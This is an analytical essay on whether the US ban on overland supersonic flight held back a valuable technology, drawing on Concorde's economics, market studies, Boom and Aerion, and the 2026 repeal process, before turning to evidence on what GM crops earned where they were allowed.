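Pan Am decided against Concorde mostly for financial reasons. According to Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat*, the airline calculated that Concorde burned two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and it expected fuel prices to soar. The makers were asking $46 million, including spare parts, for a Concorde with 108 to 128 seats. A 747 cost $25 million and carried 375 people. Concorde was therefore nearly six times as expensive per seat. Even if it did twice as much flying in a day, it would still have been about three times as expensive.

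Pan Am thought it might have to charge up to 20 percent more than the first-class fare, which was $888 for a round trip between New York and Paris. Concorde would save about three hours each way, so a first-class passenger would pay roughly $30 extra for each hour saved. On OTA's later estimate, a business traveler who earned about $11 an hour would have found that worthwhile. But most passengers were not flying first class and faced a much larger jump in price. Pan Am's planners feared that only "a few flush playboys and expense-account executives" would pay.

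Not every airline agreed. Asad Nasr, the general manager of Middle East Airlines, believed Concorde could make a profit between Beirut and New York at first-class fares with 52 percent of its seats filled. He pointed out that people had also said the first jets would burn too much fuel to make money.

Pan Am was also short of cash. It had lost $150 million since 1968 and had just renegotiated a large loan, and one member of Parliament suggested that its decision reflected its own finances more than Concorde's. Options were a poor measure of demand because airlines held them partly to avoid falling behind one another. Time reported that Japan Air Lines would no longer need its three Concordes to compete with Pan Am and TWA across the Pacific. The first cancellations therefore made later ones more likely, so the dozen cancellations weren't independent judgments of the aircraft.

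### A ban that everyone expected

The ban could have lowered Concorde's value before April 1973 if airlines already expected it, and they had good reason to, since the FAA had proposed it three years earlier. AFP's *Les États-Unis interdisent le survol de leur territoire par des avions civils* (1973), a French news agency report on the ban's adoption, calls the ban long expected but says this expectation had not influenced Pan Am and TWA, because they intended to fly Concorde over the Atlantic, not over the United States.

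Pan Am and TWA are therefore the most informative customers, because the ban left their intended routes open and they still decided against the aircraft. Together they held 14 of the 38 US options. Most of the others belonged to airlines that flew mainly within the United States, so an expected ban is harder to rule out as a reason for their decisions. Continental's spokesman said the ban was not a factor in its decision, but the airline also said it could not use Concorde effectively on its existing routes, most of which ran over land.

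According to OTA, public reaction to sonic boom tests convinced Boeing that its airliner would have to fly supersonically only over water. That eliminated about a third of the trips behind the original sales forecasts, well before Congress voted. The House of Representatives then cut off the money by 217 votes to 203, so eight members changing sides would have reversed the result. Congress had many other reasons, including rising costs, unsolved design problems and exaggerated fears that exhaust gases would destroy the ozone layer. But the vote was close enough that losing a third of the expected trips could have decided it.

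Ending the subsidy wasn't a restriction, since Boeing could still continue with private money. But neither Boeing nor any other American company built a supersonic airliner without the subsidy. This suggests that investors thought the aircraft was worth less than it would cost to develop, though by then they were valuing an aircraft they expected to be limited to ocean routes.

The FAA meant the ban to affect such calculations. It wrote in the Federal Register that it was acting early so that developers would not "miscalculate" by designing aircraft on the assumption that the agency might eventually allow booms over land. One commenter objected that the ban would make it unrealistic to seek financing for small supersonic aircraft, because a company would have to pay for designs, models and a prototype before learning whether the aircraft would be allowed to fly. The FAA replied that companies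 would have to weigh that risk against the potential market. The ban may well have destroyed some of the commercial value of small supersonic aircraft before companies had any to sell.

### Concorde over the oceans

Concorde flew commercially on routes that the overland ban did not affect. Air France and British Airways began service in January 1976, from Paris to Rio de Janeiro via Dakar and from London to Bahrain. Flights to Washington started that May, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and flights to New York in late 1977. Concorde also flew from Paris to Caracas with a stop in the Azores. By about 1979, the two airlines together were flying Concorde roughly 140 times a month.

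Concorde filled slightly under half its seats across all routes. Nasr had estimated that 52 percent would be enough for a profit, but fuel had become much more expensive since then. On the North Atlantic, Concorde filled about 70 percent of its seats and at times as many as 90 percent. Demand was concentrated on a few routes with many rich travelers. In 1982 Air France suspended its flights from Paris to Washington and Mexico City, which were half empty and contributed to losses of nearly $5 million a year. British Airways was meanwhile flying 14 round trips a week between London and New York.

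British Airways later made an operating profit on Concorde, meaning that ticket sales more than covered fuel, crews, maintenance and other running costs. That profit leaves out the cost of developing the aircraft, which taxpayers had already borne, so it does not prove that supersonic travel could pay. In 1977 the British government put development at $3.25 billion, shared between Britain and France, with another $850 million for production costs and operating losses. The manufacturers sold nine aircraft for $80 million each, and the governments gave the rest to their airlines. Spread over the 14 aircraft that entered service, development alone came to about $230 million each, almost three times the sale price.

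No realistic number of orders would have closed that gap. In 1973 the makers thought they needed at least 150 sales to break even. Even if every airline had turned every option into an order, the makers would have sold only 74. Dourado and Hammond conclude that the ban was only one contributor to Concorde's commercial failure. *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, published by the manufacturer Boom Supersonic, calls the aircraft's economics unworkable. Boom has a commercial interest in blaming the ban, which makes this concession more convincing.

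Concorde is still only a partial control, because it was never entirely free of restrictions. The United States did not let it land until 1976, for a trial period, and the New York port authority kept it off the most lucrative route until late 1977. Other countries also limited sonic booms over their territory, which reduced its advantage on routes that crossed land. Its range was also a problem, and Qantas doubted that it could fly the 3,939 miles from Sydney to Singapore with a full load.

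A larger difficulty is that Concorde was only one design, which the British and French governments chose for largely political reasons. Britain wanted to recover the prestige it had lost when American jets overtook its Comet airliner, and France wanted a high-technology industry that could compete with America's. The British manufacturers themselves had doubted that Concorde would make money. The airlines flew essentially the same 1960s design for 27 years, with no improved version to lower the cost per seat. We can be fairly confident that Concorde would have lost money even without the overland ban, but much less confident about what a private company would have built by 1990 if it had expected to sell aircraft for overland flights as well.

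### The Soviet airliner that flew over land

The Tu-144 seems at first to provide the test of demand that Concorde couldn't, because the Soviet Union let it fly supersonically over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata (now Almaty, Kazakhstan). It began carrying mail and freight in 1975 and passengers on November 1, 1977. In May 1978 an aircraft crashed on a test flight, killing two of the crew, and passenger service ended on June 1. Dourado and Hammond count 55 scheduled passenger flights in seven months, roughly one round trip a week.

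The Tu-144 was a poor aircraft. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* describes it as "cramped, noisy, and unreliable" and blames hurried development, which got a prototype into the air two months before Concorde. One broke apart at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing all six people on board and eight on the ground. The passenger version also used a lot of fuel because it needed its afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the engine's exhaust, to maintain its cruising speed. Concorde could turn its afterburners off once it had accelerated.

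The Tu-144 shows that permission to fly over land isn't enough to make a supersonic airliner succeed, but not that a reliable aircraft would have failed on the same route. The Soviet airline didn't have to attract investors or set fares that covered its costs. Officials chose its routes and ticket prices, so we can't infer much about what passengers would have paid from the 55 flights or the end of the service. A Soviet success would also have been weak evidence of demand, since a government can keep an unprofitable aircraft flying.

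### Where the ban came from

The low value of supersonic flight might explain the ban itself. After Congress ended Boeing's program, few American companies stood to lose from a rule against supersonic flight over land, and those that made subsonic jets might have gained from it. Some people go further and say the ban was meant to protect American manufacturers from Concorde. Boom Supersonic argues that if noise had been the real concern, the FAA would have set a limit on noise instead of speed. Tony Benn, a member of Parliament for Bristol who had many constituents building Concorde, suggested in 1973 that the American aircraft industry was behind the environmental pressure on the plane, but he gave no evidence in that exchange.

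Opposition to sonic booms began long before there was a Concorde to keep out. From February to July 1964 the FAA, with help from the Air Force, exposed Oklahoma City to 1,253 booms, up to eight a day. The booms reached a pressure of 2 pounds per square foot, about what the FAA expected from an American supersonic airliner and 18 times the limit it proposed in 2026. Time's *Boom Town*, written during the tests, reports that one farmer's hens had lost interest in laying and that someone had threatened to throw a bomb at the mayor.

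Interviewers spoke to almost 3,000 residents three times each. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports that many said the booms interrupted their daily lives, but the overwhelming majority thought they could learn to live with them. Dourado and Hammond describe a furious population and think the FAA hid bad news about a program it was promoting. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the area had about 750,000 inhabitants, and even a small share of them would have been a large number of angry people. Residents who thought they could learn to live with the booms had also not necessarily agreed to them. Regular supersonic service would have brought booms to many other cities.

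The timing of the ban counts against the charge of protectionism. The FAA proposed it in April 1970, while the agency was managing the development of an American supersonic airliner. The ban would have applied to that aircraft, built by Boeing, as much as to Concorde. It also left the North Atlantic open, where Pan Am and TWA had planned supersonic flights. Denying Concorde landing rights would have been a better way to shut it out. But a British minister told Parliament in February 1973 that the American government wanted Concorde to be able to land, and the US transportation secretary eventually allowed it.

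The FAA also had a practical reason to limit speed instead of noise. Pilots could not tell how strong a boom was when it reached the ground, but every supersonic aircraft had an instrument that showed whether it was flying faster than sound. None of the companies asking for a noise limit had offered evidence to base one on. The FAA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly, and allowed test flights so they could try to meet that burden. Even if this was too cautious, it is a more natural explanation for the speed limit than a plot against Concorde.

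This history partly supports the demand-pull argument. The FAA proposed the ban in 1970, when American companies still had a good deal to lose, so the proposal did not depend on the absence of an industry. By the time Boeing's program ended, manufacturers had invested about $322 million in it, and airlines had put in another $81 million to support development and reserve 122 aircraft. But the FAA did not adopt the ban until three years after proposing it, and by then that industry had gone. We can't tell whether Boeing could have stopped or softened the rule if it had still had thousands of workers building supersonic airliners. It had less reason to fight, though, because it expected a restriction and had already planned for flights over water only.

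### Shock waves as a common cause

Shock waves may have caused both the ban and the low earnings. An aircraft pushes air aside as it flies, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound. If the aircraft flies faster than that, the disturbances pile up into shock waves. Creating these waves takes energy, so the aircraft meets extra resistance, called wave drag, and its engines burn more fuel. On the way to the ground, the waves merge into two sudden changes in pressure, which make up the sonic boom.

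Engineers measure the penalty with the ratio of lift to drag. In level flight, lift equals the aircraft's weight, so

drag = weight ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio)

and a lower ratio means that the engines have to push harder for every mile. OTA reported that new wing designs had achieved a ratio above 9 in wind tunnels, which would make them about 20 percent more efficient than Concorde's wing. That implies a ratio of about 7.5 for Concorde. A large subsonic jet manages around 17. Concorde's engines therefore had to produce more than twice as much thrust for each ton of aircraft, although they turned fuel into thrust more efficiently at high speed.

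OTA's figures also give a rough idea of how much fuel mattered. If a subsonic jet costs 100 to run and a supersonic one costs 125, and doubling the price of fuel raises those costs by 19 and 33 percent, then fuel accounts for about 19 of the 100 and 41 of the 125. That difference is 22 of the extra 25. This estimate combines figures for different designs, and wave drag is only one reason a supersonic aircraft burns more fuel. Still, it suggests that once supersonic aircraft became cheaper to build, most of their remaining cost disadvantage would have come from physics, so changing the law could not have removed it.

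Flying higher weakens the boom only modestly. Doubling the distance halves the pressure of ordinary sound but leaves about 59 percent of a boom's pressure, which is inversely proportional to the distance raised to the power of three-quarters. A smaller aircraft makes a quieter boom because it displaces less air, but it has fewer seats over which to spread the cost.

The common cause accounts for weak sales over the ocean, where the fuel bill was just as high and there was no ban. It can't show that the ban was harmless, because an aircraft that is expensive to run can still lose a great deal when a government closes its best routes. A quieter boom also doesn't always come with a lower fuel bill. OTA described research on an aircraft shaped to make a quieter boom, which would have cost somewhat more to operate than a louder one. Few people could hear the difference over the Atlantic, so an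 airline would have had little reason to pay extra for such an aircraft unless it could fly supersonically over land.

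## How much of the supersonic market the overland ban closed

An airliner's price depends on how many the maker can sell, so a ban that closes routes over land also raises the cost of flying over water. Concorde lost money over the ocean, where the ban did not apply, but its sales on the Atlantic may understate what supersonic flight would have earned with every route open.

### Price, cost and sales in a circle

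*Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, the chapter on demand in OTA's 1980 report, explains that an aircraft's price depends on its production cost, which depends on how many are built, which depends on how many the airlines will buy at that price. A longer production run lowers the cost of each aircraft because the maker spreads the expense of design, tools and factories over more of them, and because workers get faster with practice. Slow production also leaves expensive equipment and specialists idle part of the time. OTA thought this explained much of what went wrong with Concorde, whose production stopped at 16 aircraft.

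An example in the chapter shows how the loop multiplies a small improvement. Suppose airlines would buy 100 supersonic aircraft if supersonic fares were 1.5 times subsonic fares, and research then takes 10 percent off the supersonic fare. More passengers choose to fly supersonically, airlines order more aircraft, and the longer production run brings the purchase price down by 30 percent. The purchase price is only one of the costs behind a fare, so this lowers fares by another 7 percent. Sales end up at about 175 aircraft, with a fare ratio of

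1.5 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.07) ≈ 1.25

The chapter gives the starting ratio as 1.5 in one sentence and 1.75 a little later. The 1.75 is probably a mistake, since going from 1.75 to 1.25 would be a cut of 29 percent, not 17.

The loop also works in reverse, with lost sales raising the price and the higher price reducing sales further. If the maker would have sold 175 aircraft at a fare ratio of 1.25, and a ban closed the routes on which 75 of them would have flown, the purchase price would rise by 43 percent, reversing the earlier cut of 30 percent, and the fare ratio would rise to 1.35. By OTA's numbers, about one in six passengers on the open routes would then go back to subsonic flights, so the maker would sell about 83 aircraft instead of 100, and the price would rise again. A ban that directly closed 43 percent of the market would therefore reduce the maker's sales by more than half.

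This calculation is rough because it relies on an example that OTA called illustrative. The same example implies that the purchase price makes up less than a quarter of the cost behind a fare, and a longer production run does not reduce fuel costs, which limits how much the loop can explain. A ban could therefore do considerably more harm than a count of closed routes suggests, but opening those routes would not have made supersonic flight as cheap as subsonic flight.

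### Which routes the ban closed

Speed is worth much more on long routes. OTA estimated that a supersonic airliner produces twice as many seat-miles per hour as a subsonic one of the same size only on flights of more than about 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 kilometers). At 1,000 nautical miles, its advantage drops to slightly over 60 percent because it spends more of its time at airports or climbing and descending. The ban therefore mainly closed the US coast-to-coast market to supersonic airliners. OTA still expected an airliner able to fly supersonically over land to have "a very much larger market" and thought it might eventually replace most long-range subsonic aircraft.

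Counting domestic flights greatly overstates the market that supersonic airliners lost to the overland ban. Dourado and Hammond point out that the United States has nearly seven domestic passenger flights for every international one. But the average nonstop flight on a US airline covers about 900 miles, and OTA found it hard to imagine supersonic airliners competing on short or even medium distances. Dourado and Hammond accept that a large supersonic jet may be practical only on busy coast-to-coast routes.

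Newer studies assess the world's air routes one at a time. In *A Methodology for Supersonic Commercial Market Estimation and Environmental Impact Evaluation*, Wen, Weit and colleagues started with the passengers who flew each route in 2018 and used Boeing's growth forecasts to project the number in business and first class up to 2050. They kept routes of 1,500 to 8,100 nautical miles with enough of these passengers to support four round trips a week in a 55-seat aircraft flying at Mach 2.2. For the case with a ban, they used an algorithm to find the best path around land. They then dropped any route on which the aircraft saved less than an hour and a half, or less than 20 percent of the trip time. The researchers were at Georgia Tech, and the European Union partly funded the work, so they had less of a stake in a high estimate than a manufacturer would.

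Wen and colleagues estimated that if every business- and first-class passenger switched to supersonic flights, 843 routes would be feasible in 2050 if supersonic flight over land were allowed and 486 if it were not. They also estimated daily flights worldwide, assuming that only some of these passengers would switch.

| Passengers who switch | Year | Daily flights, overland allowed | Daily flights, overland banned |
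|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 2050 | 34 | 21 |
| 50% | 2035 | 261 | 167 |
| 50% | 2050 | 667 | 408 |

Except in the smallest case, the ban removes 36 to 39 percent of flights. The loss is limited because many of the best routes run over water or can be diverted around land. Flights between Europe and the Middle East can follow the Mediterranean, for instance, and the ban eliminates none of the routes between Northeast and Southeast Asia. China is affected most. Its feasible domestic routes fall from 25 to two, and it loses every route to Europe and the Middle East.

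The ban in this model is worldwide, so the American ban alone would have closed less of the market than these figures suggest, and repealing it would reopen less. But the model leaves out the cost loop, which would increase the loss. It assumes that the same share of passengers would switch whether or not the ban had made aircraft more expensive. The 39 percent loss in 2050 is close to the 43 percent in the backward example above. If OTA's numbers are anywhere near right, a worldwide ban would eliminate about half of sales once the cost loop is included.

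Half the market is a large loss, but the number of flights in the model depends much more on what share of passengers switch. With overland flight allowed, raising that share from 10 to 50 percent increases the number of daily flights in 2050 almost twentyfold, while lifting the ban increases it by about 60 percent. Wen and colleagues chose 10 and 50 percent as bounds rather than estimating the share. *Global Demand Model to Estimate Supersonic Commercial Services*, a Virginia Tech study of aircraft with quieter booms, assumed 50 or 100 percent. These models are useful for estimating what fraction of the market a ban closes, but not for determining whether the whole market is large.

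A second Georgia Tech study, which Wen also worked on, shows how uncertain these estimates are. In *Sonic Boom Over-land Avoidance and the Impact on Economic Feasibility*, Pfaender, Wen and Mavris used passengers' incomes, the time saved and the fare to calculate how many would switch to supersonic flights. They kept the ban in place everywhere and modeled a slightly slower 55-seat aircraft. For 2050 they found 752 viable routes and about 1.3 million flights a year (about 3,500 a day). That is nearly nine times as many flights as Wen and colleagues found under a ban when half the passengers switched.

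The FAA paid for the second study, which also tested a stricter rule. Some shock waves travel up or bounce off the surface, bend in the upper atmosphere and come down as a faint rumble more than 100 nautical miles away. To keep these secondary booms off land, Pfaender and colleagues required aircraft in their model to stay 150 nautical miles from every coast instead of 27. That cut the number of viable routes to 371 and the number of flights by 62 percent. On these figures, a rule to keep secondary booms off land could close more of the market than the overland ban does in the other model. Concorde produced this kind of noise, and the FAA responded in 1978 with a rule on booms that reach the United States from outside.

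### Business jets as the missing first product

Dourado and Hammond don't think the ban alone caused Concorde's failure. They think it did more harm by ruling out the product a private company would naturally have built first, a small supersonic business jet.

New technologies often start as luxuries. Makers sell an expensive early version to rich customers, then use the profit and experience to build a cheaper one. Dourado and Hammond compare this to Tesla, which sold an expensive electric sports car before it sold family cars. A supersonic business jet has only a few seats to fill, and its owner may value an hour very highly. Its maker could learn how to reduce noise and cost, and which routes customers want, before risking money on an airliner. The governments behind Concorde and the American supersonic airliner started instead with aircraft of 100 to 300 seats.

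But business jets fly mostly over land. Gulfstream, which makes them, told the FAA in 2011 that only a quarter of small civil aircraft operations take place over water, and that affordable supersonic flight required ending the ban. In 2001 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, also called overland flight essential for supersonic business jets. In a 2011 paper, Bernd Liebhardt and Klaus Lütjens surveyed companies that operate business jets. Most put their chance of buying a supersonic one at zero if the ban stayed and 50 percent if it ended.

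Dourado and Hammond collected forecasts of how many such jets would sell. The forecasts cover different periods, so the table below shows them as yearly sales.

| Forecast | Number of jets | Jets per year | Who made or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | At least 200 in 10 years | At least 20 | Government advisers |
| Gulfstream, first study | 180 in 10 years | 18 | Business jet maker |
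| Gulfstream, second study | 350 in 10 years | 35 | Business jet maker |
| Meridian and Teal | 250–450 in 10 years | 25–45 | Market analysts |
| Teal Group | 400 in 20 years | 20 | Market analysts |
| StrategyOne | 220–260 in 10 years | 22–26 | Aerion, a start-up planning such a jet |
| Rolland Vincent | 600 in 20 years | 30 | Aerion |
| Supersonic Aerospace International | More than 300 | No period given | A company planning such a jet |

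The forecasts are closer together than their raw totals of 180 to 600 suggest. Even the lowest is 11 times Concorde's production run. However, companies hoping to sell the jets made or paid for five of the eight forecasts, and outsiders can't check Aerion's 2005 study, which the company described as proprietary research. The National Research Council, which had no jet to sell, gave an estimate toward the lower end.

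None of this measures the effect of the ban very well. That would require estimating sales with and without the ban by the same method. Only the survey asked about both situations, and its respondents were guessing about an aircraft that didn't exist. They could say they had a 50 percent chance of buying one without committing to anything. Still, the answer of zero under the ban is plausible for an owner who flies mainly within the United States, since an aircraft that has to stay below the speed of sound on most trips is a very expensive way to save time on the rest.

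The argument about learning is harder to test. It is strongest for the years after the 1970s, when steady sales of supersonic business jets might have paid for several generations of improvements. Critics reply that Boeing and other large manufacturers would have pushed for repeal if the market were any good. Dourado and Hammond answer that established companies tend to prefer small improvements to existing products over risky new ones. They may be right, but then the industry's silence isn't evidence for either side, and the behavior of start-ups matters more.

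### Aerion and Boom

In 2016 Dourado and Hammond named Aerion and Boom Supersonic as small companies with realistic plans to deliver a supersonic jet within a decade, but neither has done so.

Aerion shut down in May 2021 because it could not raise the money to put its business jet into production. It had reported orders worth about $11 billion, or roughly 90 aircraft at the advertised price of $120 million. The orders were placed while the ban was in force, so they don't fit well with the survey in which most operators saw no chance of buying. Aerion planned for the jet to fly slightly faster than sound over land without a boom reaching the ground, but the US rule limited speed regardless of noise, so some customers may have ordered in the hope that the rule would be repealed.

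Potential investors evidently thought Aerion's orders were worth less than the company said. They may have worried that buyers would cancel, that a new engine and airframe would cost too much, or that the ban would survive. Aerion also ran out of money during the pandemic, which was a bad time to finance any aircraft. Its collapse is evidence that a backlog of orders isn't enough to attract investors, but we can't tell from it how much of their doubt was about the law.

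Boom is a more useful case because it kept trying to build a supersonic plane after the government turned against the ban. It also started with an airliner, Overture, instead of a business jet, and meant it to make money on ocean routes. This weakens the claim that closing the business jet market shut private companies out of supersonic flight altogether.

Before the government moved to lift the ban, United Airlines, American Airlines and Japan Airlines had ordered or taken options on a total of 130 Overtures, more than the 74 options that airlines once held on Concorde. But United has committed to buy only if Overture meets its requirements. Wen and colleagues report that Boom has forecast a market for up to 2,000 Overtures in ten years. But the busiest case in their own model has 667 flights a day, which would need about 330 aircraft even if each made only two flights a day.

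In December 2025, six months after the executive order against the ban, Boom raised $300 million by going into the business of selling gas turbines to generate electricity. Yahoo Finance's *Boom Supersonic jet startup pivots to power AI data centers* (2025) reports that the data center developer Crusoe had ordered 29 of them. The backlog came to more than $1.25 billion. According to FlightGlobal's *Boom Supersonic pivots to power generation before Overture development*, the company plans to develop the turbines first and use the revenue to pay for the airliner.

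If the ban had been the main obstacle for investors, the prospect of repeal should have made it easier to raise money for the airliner itself. Investors instead funded a plan to sell turbines first. This is probably the best evidence so far that the ban was not the only serious obstacle, and perhaps not the largest. It isn't conclusive, because demand for turbines was exceptional. Boom Supersonic says the major manufacturers have backlogs through the rest of the decade, so a company with a suitable engine core might sensibly sell turbines first even if the airliner were also a good investment.

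The airliner's schedule has slipped. PaxEx.Aero, an aviation news site, noted that Boom had moved its goal of producing thrust with the engine from the end of 2025 to 2026. In November 2026, Boom first fired a prototype of the engine's core, which the turbines and the aircraft are meant to share (Ryan, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, 2026). A month earlier, United's chief executive had said that Overture would miss Boom's 2029 target (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

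### A repeal in progress

The change in US law could eventually provide better evidence than any forecast. The executive order of June 2025 gave the FAA until June 6, 2027, to finalize noise standards for certifying supersonic aircraft. In December 2026 the agency had not finalized its proposal, so the ban remained in force. The House bill that Tech Times described, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, would also need Senate and presidential approval to become law.

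The government is lifting the ban even though civil supersonic flight has earned nothing from passengers since 2003. This complicates the demand-pull argument, because a simple version of it implies that nobody should have had the means to get the ban lifted. The pressure seems to have come from expected earnings and from a wish to stay ahead of other countries, which is plain from the order's title, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*. The FAA held eight meetings with manufacturers and trade associations in August 2025, and they supported replacing the speed limit with a rule about booms. Restrictions on a technology with no revenue can evidently end when politicians believe in its future, although this ban lasted more than fifty years first.

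The FAA doesn't estimate the size of the market in its proposal. It lists the industry's revenue and profits, the number of routes and seats, and ticket prices as uncertain. The only benefit it quantifies is $2,419,771 saved on paperwork over five years. To get this figure, the FAA assumed that five operators would otherwise apply for a special authorization in each of the last three of those years. Each application costs the operator $110,928 and the agency $58,973, so 15 of them would cost about $2.55 million. Under the new rule, each operator would apply once, for a total of about $129,000. The $2.4 million measures savings on filling in and processing forms, so it isn't evidence that supersonic flight is worth little.

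The proposal would also reopen less of the market than a full repeal would. Its noise limit in effect requires aircraft to keep their booms from reaching the ground, as Boom's XB-1 did. Sound travels faster in warm air, so shock waves from a high aircraft speed up as they move down into warmer air, and they bend back upward. If the aircraft flies slowly enough, they turn back before they reach the ground.

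The highest speed at which this works can be estimated from the speed of sound at the two heights. In still air the aircraft has to travel more slowly than sound does at the ground, which is about 340 meters per second on a mild day. At cruising height the speed of sound is about 295 meters per second, so the limit is roughly

340 ÷ 295 ≈ Mach 1.15

Wind and temperature move this limit up or down. A subsonic jet cruises at about Mach 0.8, so flying at Mach 1.15 would take around an hour and a half off a five-hour cruise. Wen and colleagues counted only routes that saved more than an hour and a half, so a flight across the United States would barely qualify. They also assumed a speed of Mach 2.2 over land when they estimated what overland flight adds, and the new rule would not allow an aircraft with an ordinary boom to fly that fast there.

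NASA is working on another method with its X-59 research aircraft, whose shape keeps the shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a soft thump. It first flew faster than sound on June 5, 2026, reaching about Mach 1.1 at 43,400 feet (D'Urso, 2026, *NASA’s X-59 QueSST Goes Supersonic*). An aircraft like this could in principle fly over land at full speed. But the FAA would still forbid any boom above 0.11 pounds per square foot, however soft it sounded, because it thinks there isn't yet enough data to say what level people would tolerate. The agency gave much the same reason for the original ban in 1973. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets global standards, doesn't expect to finish its standard for quieter booms until 2031.

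### What would count as a result

Airline service is years away, but investors and manufacturers can respond as soon as they trust the new rule. Gulfstream's response may be the most informative, because it has money and customers, has studied the market twice, and told the FAA that success depended on overland flight. If it or a similar company starts building a supersonic business jet within a few years of a final rule, the ban was probably holding back a product people wanted. If none does, even after the FAA has settled the rules on takeoff and landing noise, the forecasts of 18 to 45 jets a year will look too high, though the companies could still reasonably say that Mach 1.15 over land is too slow to justify the price.

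Nonrefundable deposits on airliners would be more informative than options. Boom's success or failure would be harder to interpret, because Boom is only one company and its turbine profits might fund an airliner that investors would not have financed on its own.

Technology has changed along with the law, which makes any result harder to interpret. New supersonic engines don't need the afterburners that Concorde used to take off and accelerate, and better weather data and computer models help crews find a speed at which the boom doesn't reach the ground. The FAA gives such advances as its reason for lifting the ban. If Overture sells well in the 2030s, better engines might be the reason, and the same change in the law might have made no difference to an aircraft in 1985.

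Comparing routes flown by the same aircraft would help to separate the two causes. A better engine lowers costs over both land and water, but the change in US law matters mainly over land. If airlines buy Overtures and fly them almost entirely across the Atlantic and Pacific, the engine is the more likely explanation. If they fly many of them between New York and California, the ban was closing a market that passengers would pay for, at least with present technology.

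Weak sales would be less conclusive. Defenders of the technology could say that fifty years without customers had deprived it of several generations of improvement, and that foreign bans still closed many of the best land routes. Both points are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if sales on ocean routes were growing. If Overtures lost money on the Atlantic too, that would suggest, as Concorde's record did, that too few passengers will pay for the fuel.

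## What GM crops earned where farmers could grow them

GM crops give better evidence than supersonic aircraft of what a technology is worth without restrictions, because for three decades the same seed has been legal in some countries and banned in comparable ones. Farmers have grown GM cotton, maize, soybean and rapeseed in about thirty countries with very different climates and incomes. The market research firm AgbioInvestor (2026) put the total area at a record 216 million hectares in 2025.

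### Three comparisons at once

Hansen and Wingender estimate that bans on growing GM crops cost $69 billion a year. They compared yields across crops, across countries and over time. This let them separate the effect of GM crops from differences in weather, wealth and farm policy between countries, and from the improvements breeders make to ordinary crops all the time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country approves GM maize, and over the next ten years its maize yields rise by 50 percent and its wheat yields by 20 percent. Its farmers have no GM wheat, so the rise in wheat reflects whatever helped all the country's crops, such as good weather or cheap fertilizer. In a second country, which bans GM maize, maize yields rise by 25 percent and wheat yields by 15 percent. Maize outpaced wheat there too, probably because breeders made faster progress with it. The effect of GM seed is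 the part of the first country's lead that neither explanation covers:

(50 − 20) − (25 − 15) = 20 percentage points

Hansen and Wingender statistically analyzed 60 field crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. They dated approval from the first harvest that farmers could sell without violating a ban. They considered practice as well as law, and counted Honduras as having a ban because it allows GM maize in only three of its 18 regions.

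This method removes the effects of anything that affects all of a country's crops, or one crop everywhere, but not those of a change that affected only the GM crops, only in the approving countries, around the time of approval, such as a new subsidy for maize growers. The evidence also rests on few cases. Although the sample covers 120 countries and 60 crops, only 2 percent of the combinations of crop and country ever got GM seed, which is roughly 40 cases, judging by the size of the sample.

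### Larger harvests, mostly in poor and warm countries

Ten years after approval, farmers were planting GM varieties on about 80 percent of the land used for the approved crops. In countries that started in the 1990s, the share passed 90 percent after 20 years. GM seed costs more than ordinary seed, so such wide use is strong evidence that farmers thought it was worth the money.

After ten years, average yields were about 40 percent higher than they would have been without approval. A fifth of the land was still planted with ordinary seed, so the gain on the land planted with GM seed was about 50 percent (40 ÷ 0.8).

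GM seed raises yields only by reducing losses to pests and weeds, so it helps most where those losses are heavy and farmers have few other ways to prevent them. Frost keeps pests and weeds down, and richer farmers can afford more sprays and machinery. Hansen and Wingender therefore let the effect vary with a country's frost days and income. They estimate that in a country like India, GM maize would raise maize yields by as much as 64 percent within ten years.

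In a country like the United States, the estimates show a yield gain only for cotton, of about 20 percent over ten years, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. American farmers still plant GM maize and soybeans on most of their maize and soybean land, because the seed makes pests and weeds cheaper to control. Yield estimates leave out these savings, so they understate what the crops are worth to farmers.

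### From yields to billions of dollars

Hansen and Wingender then worked out how much of each country's harvest in 2019 depended on GM seed. If the seed had raised yields by 25 percent and farmers harvested 125 tons, 25 of those tons were due to the seed. Valued at the prices US farmers received, this extra output adds up to their estimate of $39 billion. The $69 billion is what countries with bans would have added if governments had lifted the bans ten years earlier. The share of the potential that farmers have realized is therefore

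39 ÷ (39 + 69) ≈ 36 percent

which Hansen and Wingender round to one third.

Without GM crops, the world would have produced 7 percent less maize and 5 percent less soybean in 2019. These figures are smaller than the 40 percent yield gain in the average country that approved GM crops because much of the world's GM maize and soybean grows in countries like the United States, where yields rose little. By contrast, a third of the world's cotton output depends on GM seed, and cotton growers have realized far more of their crop's potential than maize growers have.

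The one-third figure depends heavily on the less certain $69 billion. If farmers in countries with bans would have gained only half as much as Hansen and Wingender estimate, the realized share would be 53 percent, and the bans would still have eliminated nearly half of the potential gain.

The totals are too low in that they leave out savings on pest and weed control, the main benefit in rich countries, and cover only traits that farmers can already buy. *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate*, a 2026 review by Barbosa, Zurita and colleagues, describes a drought-tolerant GM wheat that yielded about 6 percent more than ordinary wheat in Argentine field trials, and up to 16 percent more in drought and heat. Wheat covers more land than any other crop, so even small gains could be worth a lot. But Hansen and Wingender hold crop prices fixed, which probably makes the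 totals too high.

### Did governments approve GM crops where they would pay most?

The estimates assume that governments' decisions had nothing to do with how much their farmers stood to gain.

Hansen and Wingender have a reasonable case for this assumption. Before GM crops went on sale, countries that later approved them and countries that later banned them had similar growing conditions, farm productivity and income per person. In the ten years before a country approved a GM crop, its yields of that crop followed the same trend relative to other crops as yields elsewhere. Governments might still have timed their approvals to suit their farmers, so Hansen and Wingender also ran the analysis as if every approving country had started in 1996, when the seed first went on sale. The results were similar, though less precise. They attribute the bans mostly to how strongly the public objected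 when the question first came up, and those objections had little to do with insects or weeds.

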